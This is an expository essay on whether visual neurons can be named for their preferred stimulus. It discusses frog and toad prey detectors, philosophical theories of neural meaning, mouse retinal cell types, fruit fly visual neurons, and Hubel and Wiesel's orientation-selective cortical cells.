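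Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. A peak is one point on a tuning curve, and most of a cell's responses lie elsewhere on it. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, point out that the boundaries of objects are rare in images, although most cells in the visual cortex respond best to bars and edges. The same cells respond less vigorously to texture and gradual shading. In an invented example, a cell fires 50 spikes a second to its preferred stimulus, which is present 1 per cent of the time, and an average of 5 spikes a second to everything else. The preferred stimulus then accounts for only about 9 per cent of the cell's spikes. A name based on that stimulus describes only this small part of the cell's output, and anyone who uses the name has to decide whether the other 91 per cent is noise or information.

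Colour vision is a good reason to take the middling responses seriously. The eye has three types of cone, each responding to a broad range of wavelengths. One type responds best to yellowish-green light. Calling it a yellow-green detector would describe its peak correctly, but people also need that cone to see red. As Sejnowski and Lehky explain, the response of any one cone is ambiguous, because a dim light at its best wavelength can produce the same response as a bright light at another, but the three responses together distinguish a very large number of colours. A neuron that works like a cone has a preferred stimulus but no trigger feature.

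The argument also leaves out what happens after the cell fires. A cell affects the animal only through the cells that receive its signals, and those cells might use its response to edges for something other than finding edges.

### A network that learned curvature from shading

In *Network model of shape-from-shading* (1988), Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski describe an artificial neural network that estimates how a surface curves from its shading. Each unit in such a network gives its inputs positive or negative weights, adds them up, and converts the total into a graded output.

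The network had three layers. The 122 input units were modelled on retinal cells, with a centre and an opposing surround. The 24 output units represented the amount and direction of the surface's curvature. Between them were 27 "hidden" units, whose weights came from training. The training set held 2,000 computer-made images of smooth, matt, curved surfaces, lit from various directions. After each image, a learning procedure compared the output with the correct answer and adjusted every weight slightly to reduce the error. After about 40,000 presentations, the network's outputs correlated with the correct values at 0.9 on average, and it also did well on images outside the training set.

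Most of the hidden units in Lehky and Sejnowski's network developed oriented receptive fields, much like those of cells in V1. A physiologist who tested them with slits of light would have called them bar or edge detectors, but the training images contained no sharp boundaries, so the units could not have learned to find any. When tested with bars of light, the output units also behaved like some V1 cells, responding best to one orientation and much less when the bar was too long.

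The hidden units' functions became clear only from their connections to the output layer. Some units provided information mainly about the direction in which the surface curved most. Others distinguished bulges from hollows, and a few, with round receptive fields, helped to compare the surface's greatest and least curvature. Lehky and Sejnowski called a unit's pattern of outgoing connections its "projective field", and argued that a neuron's receptive field alone is a poor guide to its function. The same three types of unit appeared when they retrained the network several times from different random weights.

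This counterexample is a strong objection to inferring a neuron's name from its best stimulus. Both premises would be true, since the units do respond well to bars and the effective stimuli share an oriented contrast, but the conclusion that a unit signals a bar would be false.

The network is much weaker as an account of the visual cortex. It shows that cells with these receptive fields could help recover shape from shading, but not that any cell in a cat or monkey does so. Sejnowski and Lehky noted that nobody had yet demonstrated cortical cells that respond specifically to curvature, and they proposed testing real cells with shaded surfaces. They had also chosen the form of the inputs and outputs and simplified the problem, for instance by assuming that light always comes from above. The network is also not evidence against edge detection in particular, because the same cell in V1 might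 contribute to both finding edges and judging curvature, depending on which later cells one looks at.

Projective fields are also harder to use in a brain. The network's designers had decided what every output unit stood for, so they could work backwards from the outputs. Nobody has assigned meanings to the cells that receive signals from a V1 neuron, so a physiologist trying to interpret them faces the same problem one stage further on.

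### Fly, food or small dark moving thing?

Philosophers took up the frog because they wanted to know how anything physical, such as a burst of spikes, can be about something else, and the frog looked like a simple case. It snaps at small dark moving objects, including lead pellets. Whether snapping at a pellet is a mistake depends on what the signal in the frog's visual system means. Most people would say it is a mistake, which implies that the signal meant something that was not true of the pellet.

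| If the signal means | Snapping at a fly is | Snapping at a small beetle is | Snapping at a pellet is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fly" | correct | a mistake | a mistake |
| "food" | correct | correct | a mistake |
| "small dark moving thing" | correct | correct | correct |

All three candidates fit the same recordings, since the cell fires in every column. One simple proposal is that a signal means whatever causes it, which would make mistakes impossible. Pellets cause the signal, so it would mean "fly or pellet", and the frog would be right about both. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or", according to *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a survey in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*.

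Many philosophers have tried to use the idea of biological function to explain how a signal can misrepresent its cause. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to, and a signal might likewise have the function of marking flies even when a pellet sets it off. Supporters of this approach, known as teleosemantics, disagree about which function matters.

Fred Dretske's version starts from indication. A signal indicates a fly only if a fly is there and, given suitable background conditions, the signal makes that certain. By this very strict standard, the invented bug cell, with its 18 per cent, would not indicate bugs at the pond unless the background conditions somehow excluded seeds and leaves. A signal represents whatever it has the function of indicating, so it can go wrong by failing to perform that function. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues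 that Dretske's attempt to join correlation to function fails, although he thought that parts of the failure pointed towards a better theory.

Dretske himself raised another difficulty, using sea bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets steer them down towards oxygen-free mud, where they thrive, but a bar magnet held above them will draw them up to their deaths. In that case the bacteria's magnets have failed if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. In 1986 Dretske argued that only an animal able to learn new ways of recognising the same thing can have signals with a definite meaning, because no fixed list of nearer causes would then cover all the ways it might come to recognise that thing. This seems to rule out every inborn sensory system, probably including the frog's,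 and he later dropped it as a general requirement.

Jerry Fodor thought that function could not settle what a neuron detects. Suppose that where frogs live, all flies are small dark moving things and all small dark moving things are flies. A frog that snaps at one kind of thing also snaps at the other, and gets the same number of meals under either description. Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, makes the point with flies and "ambient black nuisances". Saying that evolution selected a mechanism *for* catching flies is different from saying that it selected one for catching black nuisances. But if the flies are the nuisances, evolution would have produced the same frog either way, so it gives no reason to prefer one description of the function.

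One reply comes from foraging theory, the branch of evolutionary biology that studies how animals should search for food. *Darwin and Disjunction* argues that a representation makes sense as the solution to an evolutionary problem only when it is described in certain ways, and that foraging theory's generalisations depend on those descriptions. For example, "catches food" helps explain why a frog with better aim leaves more offspring, while "catches black specks" explains it only with some further fact about the specks. This seems right about how biologists explain things, but it's less clear that it settles what the signal represents in the frog's visual system, which may not use the biologists' description.

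The survey describes a version of Fodor's problem that remains even if his example is unrealistic because ponds are full of small dark things that aren't flies. Evolution favored the frog's visual system because it responded to small dark moving things and because this response led to food. Both facts belong to the same causal explanation, no matter how many small dark moving things aren't food. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander gave the most developed answers, which they based on different parts of that explanation.

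Millikan holds that what a signal means depends on the system that uses it. In the frog, this system aims and shoots out the tongue, and its function is to get food. When it succeeded in the past, and so helped frogs to survive, there was food where the signal had directed it. The signal therefore means "food here, now". The food need not have been there every time, or even usually, so her theory allows for a signal that is right 18 per cent of the time. In *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, Millikan (1991) compares her theory with Dretske's and with a version of teleosemantics that Fodor had considered and then rejected.

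Critics object that Millikan's method yields meanings that are far too detailed. An infected fly would not have helped the frog, and neither would a healthy one with a crow standing next to it, so the signal would seem to mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replies that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or crows, so the visual system can't have the function of producing signals that correspond to them. Philosophers still dispute whether this reply rescues the original theory or changes it, but it does appeal to what the eye is sensitive to, which is where Neander began.

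Neander held that a sensory state represents the kind of cause the visual system has the function of responding to. A frog's eye is sensitive to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value, and evolution can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. On her view, the signal therefore means something like "small dark moving thing". She argued that this also suits the science of vision, which usually explains how animals get from an object's visible surface to the properties that matter to them.

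Neander's theory has the awkward consequence that a frog snapping at a pellet has not misperceived it (last row of the table). The theory still allows for some errors. Frogs with damage to a part of the brain called the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs, which are neither small nor prey-like, so the signal misrepresents its cause. Whether the theory allows for enough error depends on how strongly one feels that the frog misperceived the pellet, rather than only failed to get food.

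Other philosophers have proposed that a frog's signal means "small dark moving food", gone back to "fly", or accepted that the signal has no single exact meaning. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the proposed solutions is convincing.

Millikan's and Neander's answers call for different evidence, so some progress on their disagreement is possible in naming neurons. Neander's answer is close to "convexity detector", which a physiologist can test by changing one property of the stimulus at a time and seeing whether the firing changes. Millikan's is close to "bug perceiver", and supporting it requires knowing what the rest of the frog does with the signal and how that helped its ancestors. Lettvin and colleagues had much better evidence of the first kind than of the second.

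### Four tests of a name

Anyone who wants to check a neuron's name can apply four tests.

1. Sensitivity: how often does the neuron respond when the named thing is present?
2. Specificity: how often does it stay silent when the thing is absent?
3. Prediction: does the name correctly predict the neuron's responses to natural stimuli that nobody used in choosing it?
4. Use: do later neurons, or the animal's behaviour, depend on the neuron's firing in the way the name implies?

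Sensitivity and specificity both depend on how many spikes count as a response. Raising the threshold from one spike to a burst of ten lowered the invented bug cell's sensitivity from 90 to 30 per cent and raised its specificity from 98 to 99.95 per cent. A single pair of figures can therefore leave out much of how a graded neuron responds. Specificity also means little without some idea of how often the named thing appears outside the laboratory, because false alarms matter more when it is rare.

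The scores also depend on the name, and a more modest name can turn a mediocre detector into an excellent one without any change in the neuron. Suppose the pond's 10,000 moving objects include 200 small dark specks besides the 50 bugs, and the cell's only false alarms are to 199 of those specks. As a detector of small dark moving things, the same cell responds to 244 out of 250 and to nothing else, so its sensitivity is 98 per cent and its specificity is perfect.

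A prediction test is fair only if the physiologist writes down the prediction before recording. Otherwise almost any response to a cluttered film will fit the label "bug detector", because there is usually something small and dark in the frame. The test is also more informative when the physiologist tests a rival description too. A neuron that fires to most of the bugs in a film might be responding to local contrast, and the physiologist can find out only by comparing how well "bug" and "local contrast" predict the whole recording, including the stretches without bugs.

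Testing whether a frog uses a neuron's firing to catch flies requires an intervention. Recording while the frog hunts can show that the neuron fires when the frog snaps, but the sight of the fly might cause both independently. Stronger evidence comes from stimulating such neurons to see whether the frog snaps when no fly is present, or silencing them to see whether it ignores a fly. Negative results are hard to interpret, because if the frog still catches flies after one cell is silenced, neighbouring cells may have done the same job.

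## Bug detectors tested on prey, predators and natural scenes

The MIT group never recorded from a "bug perceiver" in a hunting frog. From the early 1960s, the zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert and coworkers instead started from behaviour, counting how often common toads turned towards various moving objects. They then searched the toad's visual system for neurons whose firing varied across these objects in the same way.

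### Toads, worms and antiworms

A hunting toad first turns towards its prey, then follows it, looks at it with both eyes and snaps. It rarely turns towards something that doesn't resemble prey, so the number of turns per minute is a fair measure of how much an object looks like prey to the toad.

Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, used black shapes moving across a white background. The smallest was a square 2.5 millimetres wide, and the rest were stripes of the same width, up to ten times as long. The laboratory called a stripe that moved along its own length a "worm" and the same stripe moving broadside on an "antiworm". Toads turned more often towards a worm as it got longer, within limits, and less often towards an antiworm. The two have the same area and darkness, so the description "small dark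 moving thing" leaves out the object's orientation relative to its movement, which matters a great deal to a toad.

Ewert and colleagues then compared the turning of 20 toads with the firing of neurons in paralysed toads that saw the same shapes. For each class of neuron they calculated two correlations, one for worms and one for antiworms. A correlation of 1 means the neurons' average firing changed in step with the toads' turning as the stripe got longer. The retinal classes R2, R3 and R4 are the toad's counterparts of the frog's convexity, moving-edge and dimming detectors.

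| Class | Location | Correlation for worms | Correlation for antiworms |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| R3 | Retina | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| R4 | Retina | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| TH3 | Thalamus and pretectum | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| T5(1) | Tectum | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| T5(2) | Tectum | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Every class of cell did well on worms, so the classes differed only in how they did on antiworms. The T5(2) cells did best and the R2 cells second best. Ewert and colleagues concluded that the retina begins to distinguish worms from antiworms and the tectum completes the distinction.

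The correlations alone are thin support for this. Each one rests on five lengths of stripe, and the gap between 0.8 and 0.9 is small. A correlation also compares only the shapes of two curves, so a neuron could score well in both columns and still fire as much to antiworms as to worms. To deal with this, Ewert and colleagues also calculated a contrast between the average response to a worm, W, and to the same stripe as an antiworm, A:

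D = (W − A) ÷ (W + A)

A neuron that responds only to the worm scores +1, and one that responds equally to both stimuli scores 0. The T5(2) cells again matched the toads most closely, but no class of neuron responded only to worms.

Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* reports better evidence, from toads that were free to move. One T5(2) cell had a receptive field off to the toad's side. When a worm entered it, the cell's firing rose steeply, and the toad began to turn just after the peak. Another cell, with its receptive field in front of the toad, fired rapidly before the snap and was silent during it. An antiworm evoked one or two spikes, and the toad stayed motionless. When a toad was inattentive, even a worm evoked only weak firing, and the toad did nothing.

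Recordings alone can't show that the firing causes the turn, so the interventions matter more. Ewert destroyed the pretectum, a region next to the tectum that inhibits it, while recording from a T5(2) cell. The cell then fired extremely strongly and no longer distinguished worms from antiworms, and the toad treated every moving object as prey. In other toads, applying a current to the layer of the tectum that contains these cells produced hunting movements with no prey in view. Neither result isolates the T5(2) cells, because the current must have excited many others and the pretectum does more than adjust T5(2) cells. But these cells also send fibres to the motor centres for the jaw and tongue, as expected if they carry a signal for snapping.

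The lesion result is evidence against a bug detector in the eye. The retina was undamaged, so its R2 cells were presumably responding to worms and antiworms much as before, yet the toad could no longer tell them apart. The eye also lacks information about distance. In freely moving toads, neurons in the tectum responded according to an object's real size, while retinal cells responded according to the visual angle it filled. This limitation also weakened Barlow's match between a receptive field and a fly, and it suggests that an R2 cell could not distinguish a nearby insect from something larger farther away. The R2 cells, and by extension the frog's convexity detectors, seem to be an early stage of prey recognition whose output later cells correct.

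Ewert considered "worm detector" as a name for T5(2) cells but preferred "prey detector". The cells fire to many shapes besides worms, and they fire more strongly the better an object fits the toad's category of prey. This is close to Barlow's idea that firing signals certainty. By the four tests, the name does well on use and reasonably well on sensitivity and specificity, provided that "prey" means whatever a toad tries to catch, a broad definition that includes strips of card. The category isn't fixed, because toads that learn to take food from a hand become much less selective about shape.

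The name has the least support on the prediction test, since most of the evidence comes from plain stripes on plain backgrounds. One result suggests that the toad relies on something simpler than prey. Toads snap at the front of a black worm on a white background, but at the back of a white worm on a black background, so they usually miss the white worm. In both cases they aim at the edge where the background gets darker, and the firing of T5(2) cells shows the same reversal.

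Mollon raised another problem for Barlow's fly detectors in 1977, pointing out that cells with these properties had been found in the retinas of many vertebrates, including primates, not just insect-eating frogs. A diet of flies therefore can't be the general explanation for why such cells exist. The finding leaves open what frogs use them for, because related animals can inherit the same cell and use it differently.

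### The mouse's W3 cells

Mice have a cell of this sort, called the W3 cell. It is the most numerous type of ganglion cell in the mouse retina and has the smallest receptive field. In humans, cats and macaques, the ganglion cells with the smallest and densest fields behave rather like the pixels of a camera, passing on a detailed picture for the brain to analyse. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2012) expected W3 cells to do the same, and tested this in *The most numerous ganglion cell type of the mouse retina is a selective feature detector*.

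Zhang and colleagues took retinas from mice in which W3 cells glow, projected films onto them and recorded the spikes. The first film came from a camera on the head of a rat roaming an enclosure. Most other ganglion cells fired vigorously in response, but the three W3 cells tested, each with the film at 25 different positions, fired no spikes in 250 seconds.

A running animal's view is full of violent movement, so the experimenters next tested what a mouse might see when it freezes. They took film of an owl from a stationary camera and shifted it so that a W3 cell's receptive field fell on 81 different places in the scene. During one 12-second approach by the owl, they counted 74 spikes in total, fewer than one per place. W3 cells hardly responded to this film of a real predator, and they don't transmit a general picture of the world.

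The wiring that Zhang and colleagues inferred explains why the cells stay silent in both cases. Between the light receptors and the ganglion cells lie bipolar cells, some of which respond when light increases and others when it decreases. Their connections to a W3 cell are rectified, meaning that each can add excitation but not subtract it. Suppose a pattern of fine stripes shifts, so that half of the receptive field's centre brightens by one unit and the other half dims by one. A cell that summed the light would register 1 − 1 = 0. A W3 cell receives one unit from each kind of bipolar cell, for a total of 2. In the experiments, W3 cells fired when stripes as narrow as 23 micrometres switched between light and dark, but not when the stripes were half that width and each bipolar cell's receptive field covered both light and dark stripes.

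The surround works in the same way but inhibits the cell, through neurons called amacrine cells that carry signals sideways across the retina. A simplified formula for the result is

response = max(0, C − k × S)

where C is the total change of light in the centre, S is the total change in the surround, counting brightening and dimming both as positive, and k is the strength of the inhibition. In W3 cells k is unusually large. A spot of light only twice as wide as the centre silenced them completely, and so did a striped pattern that moved in the surround at the same time as one in the centre. The excitation also arrives about 30 milliseconds later than in many other ganglion cells, which gives the inhibition time to cancel it.

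A W3 cell fires only when something small moves and everything around it is still or blank. When a rat turns its head, the whole image moves, so S is large and the cell stays silent. An owl close to the camera fills much of the view with moving feathers. Even at the edge of the bird, about half of the surround moves with the centre, which is enough to suppress the cell.

W3 cells are densest in the lower part of the retina, which receives light from above, and a distant bird appears as a small dark patch against a sky with almost no pattern. Zhang and colleagues therefore moved a dark bird silhouette across a blank screen. They used a shape that Tinbergen had used to provoke escape in animals, scaled to match an owl with a one-metre wingspan. At the size the owl would appear from 14 metres, about 4°, the cells fired strong bursts. At 7 metres they fired less but still reliably, and at 3 metres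 they did not fire. An owl attacking at five wingspans a second would take 2.8 seconds to cover 14 metres, so a mouse that responded to the first burst would have some time to run.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that W3 cells may serve as alarm neurons for birds of prey. They reported that they first found that the cells needed a small moving spot on a plain background, and then looked for a natural event that would provide one. The bird silhouette they used moved sideways and did not approach. The response to it shows that a distant bird could set off a W3 cell, but not that the cell detects birds, since an insect one centimetre across, 14 centimetres from the mouse's eye, would cast an image of the same size.

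*Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting*, a review of the brain circuits behind hunting, instead describes the W3 cell as acting as a kind of "bug detector", but says the evidence for any role in hunting is inadequate. Researchers have therefore linked the same responses to detecting both predators and prey. In *An excitatory amacrine cell detects object motion*, Kim, Soto and Kerschensteiner (2015) say only that the cells respond selectively to movements of small objects, which fits both interpretations.

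By the four tests, "predator alarm" is a hypothesis with some good early evidence. The cells detected the silhouette at the right distances but were almost useless for detecting the owl on film. Their silence during the rat's film is limited evidence of specificity, because the camera pointed at the lower half of the view and the false alarms that matter would come from leaves, insects and harmless birds overhead. The 2012 study did not silence the cells in a living mouse to see whether it still fled. The evidence of use is stronger for another type, the transient OFF alpha cell, which research cited in a later study by Larissa Höfling and colleagues links to freezing and escape when a dark shape expands overhead.

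W3 cells also support Mollon's remark about the frog. Zhang and colleagues matched them to a rabbit cell called the local edge detector, and found close relatives in the retinas of cats and macaques. If these are all versions of one ancient cell type, the mouse's version may well warn of owls, but that is unlikely to be the function of the type as a whole.

### Three more small-field cells

In 2017 Jason Jacoby and Gregory Schwartz described three further ganglion cell types in the mouse. Like W3 cells, they have small receptive fields and strong surrounds, fire when light comes on and when it goes off, and respond to small moving objects. Jacoby (2017) reports in *At the Bench* that the most extreme type responds best to spots less than 90 micrometres wide on the retina and stops firing when spots are wider than 250 micrometres. The three types differ from one another, and from the local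 edge detector, in the sizes, speeds and kinds of motion that excite them.

A phrase like "small-object detector" therefore no longer identifies a single cell type. An experimenter who tested only a few spots could easily lump several types together under one name. Jacoby and Schwartz named their cell types HD1, HD2 and UHD, for high definition and ultra-high definition, because the small receptive fields suggested that the cells might be packed as densely as the pixels of a modern screen. These names don't imply that the cells detect insects or owls. They do suggest that the cells transmit pictures, though, and work on the W3 cell had already shown that small, densely packed cells need not do so.

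### Mice hunting crickets

Mice hunt insects, so researchers can test directly which ganglion cells help them do it. In *Cell-type-specific binocular vision guides predation in mice*, Johnson, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2021) filmed mice and crickets with five cameras to work out where the cricket appeared in the mouse's view. As a mouse closed in, it tilted its nose down and kept the cricket within the region that both eyes see. Mice with one eye took 86 seconds on average to catch a cricket, compared with 9 seconds for mice with two.

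Binocular vision depends on ganglion cells whose fibres stay on their own side of the brain, where they meet fibres crossing over from the other eye. In mice, these uncrossed cells make up less than 2 per cent of ganglion cells, and Johnson and colleagues found them in only nine of more than 40 types. The team bred mice in which a toxin would kill the uncrossed cells, and injected it into both eyes. The toxin killed 82 per cent of them but left no blind patch, because other cells cover the same region.

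The treated mice took 39 seconds to catch a cricket, compared with 20 for the controls. They ran as fast as before and began their first approach as promptly, but they lost the cricket more often on the way and bit less often when they reached it. Mice that lost about 15 per cent of their ganglion cells regardless of type hunted as well as ever, so the deficit depends on which cells are missing. Nobody obtained this kind of evidence about how frogs use their bug perceivers.

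To find out which of the nine types respond to prey, Johnson and colleagues measured the crickets' size and speed as the mouse would see them, then made a matching stimulus. This was a dark bar, 5.7° long and 2.2° high, that moved along its own length, much like Ewert's worm stimuli. They scored each cell by the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every threshold, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five types scored 0.91 or more, and the other four scored between 0.59 and 0.72.

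Only two of the five types signalled the bar by firing more. The other three normally fire at a high rate and paused as the bar passed. Cells are usually named for whatever makes them fire most, a method that would probably never connect those three with prey. The scores come from one to five cells of each type and measure how well the cells signal the bar when no leaves or pebbles are present. Four of the five types respond to changes in contrast generally, so their specificity for crickets is presumably poor. Johnson and colleagues sensibly kept the types' existing names and said that all or some of the five guide the hunt.

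W3 cells and the other cells specialized for small moving objects send no uncrossed fibres, so the toxin did not affect them and they can't account for the deficit in these mice. They could still help a mouse notice the cricket, since that part of the hunt was normal.

Later work has concentrated on one of the five, the sustained ON alpha cell, which normally fires steadily in the light. *Visual pursuit behavior in mice maintains the pursued prey on the retinal region with least optic flow* reported that a hunting mouse holds its prey on a part of the retina that roughly coincides with where these cells are most densely packed. A 2025 study, *Task-specific regional circuit adaptations in distinct mouse retinal ganglion cells*, found that the circuitry of these cells differs in that region in ways that should help with catching prey. The paper explicitly declines to propose that any single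 type supports hunting. Its result also complicates naming cells by type, because "prey cell" might suit a sustained ON alpha cell in one part of the eye better than a cell of the same type in another.

### A new role from natural film

Another of the five types is the transient suppressed-by-contrast cell, so named because almost any local change of light stops it firing. Researchers had already proposed that it helps blank out vision during rapid eye movements, or detects when the image is out of focus.

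Höfling, Szatko and colleagues (2024), in *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, used natural film to find another role for a retinal feature detector. Mice see green and ultraviolet light, so the film was shot outdoors with a camera that records both. The researchers showed it to isolated retinas, recorded from thousands of cells, and trained an artificial neural network to predict each cell's response. They then searched for the image sequence that would excite each cell most. The search would take longer than a recording from a living cell allows, so they ran it on the network, starting from a random sequence and changing it step by step until the predicted response peaked.

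For most cells of the suppressed-by-contrast type, the peak stimulus was green light dimming while ultraviolet brightens. New electrode recordings confirmed that real cells fire to this stimulus and that most of the other stimuli suppress them. The light changes in the same way when the view moves from the ground to the sky, so Höfling and colleagues suggested that the cell signals to the rest of the brain whether the mouse is looking at ground or sky. This matters because a dark moving spot is more likely to be a predator against the sky and prey against the ground.

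They checked this against the film, which cut between clips, sometimes from ground to sky. The suppressed-by-contrast cells separated ground-to-sky cuts from all other cuts better than any other type did, but their average score was only 0.68. This means that such a cell responds more strongly to a randomly chosen ground-to-sky cut than to a randomly chosen other cut about two times in three, which makes it a poor detector on its own. Under standard assumptions, ten such cells together would reach about 0.93 if their errors were independent, but the errors of neighbouring cells are unlikely to be.

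This work does much better on the prediction test than the older names because it used natural scenes from the start. The test still isn't clean, since the cuts came from the same film that had trained the network. A computer search can examine far more stimuli than a physiologist with a set of slides, but like the old procedure, it has the weakness of returning only one best stimulus. Höfling and colleagues acknowledged this and then mapped how the cells respond to other combinations of green and ultraviolet. Nobody had yet removed the cells to see whether mice need them to tell ground from sky.

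The suppressed-by-contrast cell now has at least four proposed functions, including signalling prey. Höfling and colleagues noted that the visual functions they reviewed could all be real, and took this as a sign of how hard it is to assign one feature to each type of ganglion cell. The cell has kept its old name throughout, probably because the name implies so little about its function.

### Separate detectors or a joint code in the fly

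Fruit flies allow a more thorough test, because researchers can switch off one type of neuron at a time in a behaving animal. LC neurons, of which 57 types are known, connect the parts of a fly's brain that analyse images to the central brain. Earlier work had matched each of several types to one stimulus and one behaviour. LPLC2 cells respond to a looming object and drive an escape take-off. LC11 cells respond to small moving spots, much like a bug detector, and contribute to freezing. LC10a cells help a courting male to follow a female.

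Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, silenced 23 types of visual neuron, one at a time, in male flies and filmed them courting. DANDI Archive's *Public Dandisets* lists 459 of these sessions. Silencing LPLC2 cells, which are linked to escape, or LC11 cells, which are linked to freezing, changed the mixture of the males' two kinds of song. This should not happen if each type is a separate detector for its own behaviour. Males with silenced LC10a cells failed to start chasing, as expected, but males with silenced LC6 cells chased more persistently than normal. Silencing any one type disrupted courtship less than blindness did.

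Testing every combination of 23 types in real flies would take more than eight million experiments, so Cowley and colleagues built an artificial network to test them instead. The network takes images of the female as the male would have seen her, passes them through 23 units, one for each silenced type, and outputs the male's movement and song. When training the network on data from a male with silenced LC6 cells, the researchers set the LC6 unit to zero, and they did the same for every other type. Each unit therefore had to affect the network's output the way the corresponding cells affect the fly's behaviour.

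In the trained network, most units responded to some mixture of the female's size, position and rotation, and most contributed to several parts of courtship. Switching off one unit had little or no effect on how well the network predicted a normal male's behaviour, but switching off the right group had a large effect. This suggests that the LC types act jointly, and that a name like "small-spot detector" describes only part of what a type does.

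How much to trust this result depends on how closely the network's units resemble the real cells. The network was trained only on behaviour, not on neural recordings, yet it accounted for about 35 per cent of the explainable variation in the responses of five real LC types to a simulated female. That is impressive for such a model, but individual units could still easily be wrong. Independent support comes from a map of a female fly's brain, in which about 56 per cent of the cell types that receive signals from LC neurons receive them from two or more LC types. The effects on song are harder to interpret because males sing one of their songs mainly when close to the female, so silencing an LC type could change the song simply by changing how near the male stays.

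Cowley and colleagues also allowed for an exception in escape, which has to be fast and reliable and for which a fly may well rely on a single channel. LPLC2 cells connect directly to the giant fibre, the neuron that triggers take-off, and "looming detector" is a good description of what they supply to it. In the network, the same cells also track a female's size and help set how fast a male follows her, and the name is misleading for those functions.

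## Bar and edge cells in the visual cortex, and the rival description as filters

Names for cells in the visual cortex usually refer to simple shapes rather than prey or predators. The names "bar cell" and "edge cell" still depend on which shapes the experimenters chose to show, although they seem safer than "bug detector" because they sound like summaries of an experiment. In the late 1970s a group at Berkeley argued that bars and edges had been the wrong choice and that the cells were better described as filters.

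### The edge of a glass slide

Hubel and Wiesel began working together in 1958, intending to map cortical cells with small spots of light, as Kuffler had done in the retina. For about a month the cells barely responded to spots or rings. Then, during a nine-hour recording, a cell "went off like a machine gun" over the loudspeaker, in Hubel's words, as they pushed a glass slide into place. The cell was responding to the shadow of the slide's edge, a straight dark line, and only within a narrow range of orientations.

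In Nautilus' *The Accident That Led to Machines That Can See*, Wiesel, aged 97, recalls that he and Hubel couldn't repeat the effect until they thought of changing the angle of the slide's edge. The article describes the line as appearing on a projector screen, but according to Hubel, they were still shining light straight into the cat's eye.

Hubel and Wiesel worried for months that the effect was an optical artefact, like the rays that seem to come from street lamps when you squint. They were convinced it was real when several cells recorded one after another along a single electrode track preferred different orientations, which a flaw in the eye's optics could hardly cause. In the 1959 study, nine of the 45 cells responded to stimulation of either eye, and each of these cells had receptive fields of the same shape and orientation in both eyes.

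Hubel and Wiesel explained orientation selectivity by mapping receptive fields. One cell had a vertical strip, 1° wide and 4° long, where light inhibited it, with a region on each side where light excited it. A vertical slit of light could cover the strip alone, where its effects combined, but a horizontal slit always covered some of the strip and some of the sides, whose effects cancelled out. Another cell had only two regions, a small inhibitory one and a much larger excitatory one to its right. It responded strongly to a boundary between light and dark, but shifting the boundary slightly, so that light entered the inhibitory region, abolished the response. The names "bar cell" and "edge cell" come from fields like these two.

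### Simple, complex and hypercomplex cells

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, divided 303 cells into two classes. They called 233 simple, because a map of each cell's receptive field, made with small spots of light, accounts for its behaviour. Each field has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions. The effects of light add up within a region, the two kinds of region oppose each other, and the map roughly predicts the response to other shapes, still or moving. Ganglion cells meet the same conditions, but their regions are concentric, while a simple cell's regions lie side by side with straight borders. The direction of these borders sets the cell's preferred orientation. Turning a slit more than 5 to 10 degrees from that orientation usually weakened the response greatly.

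The other 70 cells were complex. They also needed a line or edge at a particular orientation, but its exact position mattered much less. One responded to a narrow horizontal slit anywhere in a field 3° across, but not to a rectangle of light that filled the upper or lower half of the field. A simple cell would have added up the light in the rectangle. Another complex cell responded to a vertical edge anywhere along a stretch of about 16°. It fired when the light came on if the bright side was on the left, and when the light went off if the bright side was on the right. Many complex cells responded weakly or not at all to small spots, which ruled out the usual way of mapping their fields.

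In 1965 Hubel and Wiesel added hypercomplex cells, which respond to a line of the right orientation only if it is short enough. If the line extends too far at one or both ends, the response falls, sometimes to nothing. Mollon describes a higher grade of hypercomplex cell that responds to a narrow tongue of light or dark in either of two perpendicular orientations, and suggests it might measure curvature. Hubel and Wiesel first found hypercomplex cells in areas next to V1, and later estimated that they make up perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of cells in V1 itself. By 1981 Hubel thought the name awkward, because Bogdan Dreher had found cells that preferred short lines but were otherwise like simple cells. Hubel preferred "end-stopped", which can describe a simple or a complex cell.

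The three classes suggested a wiring scheme in which each is built from the one before:

1. A simple cell receives excitation from a row of cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus whose ON centres lie along a straight line. A slit along the line excites all of them at once. Light beside the line falls on their inhibitory surrounds, which produces the simple cell's inhibitory flanks.
2. A complex cell receives excitation from many simple cells with the same preferred orientation but slightly different positions. A line anywhere in the complex cell's field excites at least one of them.
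3. A hypercomplex cell receives excitation from one complex cell and inhibition from another, whose field lies just beyond the end of the preferred line. A short line activates only the exciting cell, but a longer one activates both.

Hubel and Wiesel called their schemes for simple and complex cells tentative and warned against taking them literally, because they had no direct evidence of which cells were connected. Their indirect evidence came from the arrangement of the cortex. When an electrode went straight down, all the cells it met preferred the same orientation, so the cells that would have to be connected under the schemes lie close together. When the electrode went in at a slant, the preferred orientation changed. In one spider monkey, it shifted by about 10 degrees every 50 micrometres, through 53 successive orientations without a large jump. Like the layers in the frog's tectum,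 this orderly arrangement is good evidence that orientation matters to the animal's brain and wasn't just a convenient variable for the experimenters.

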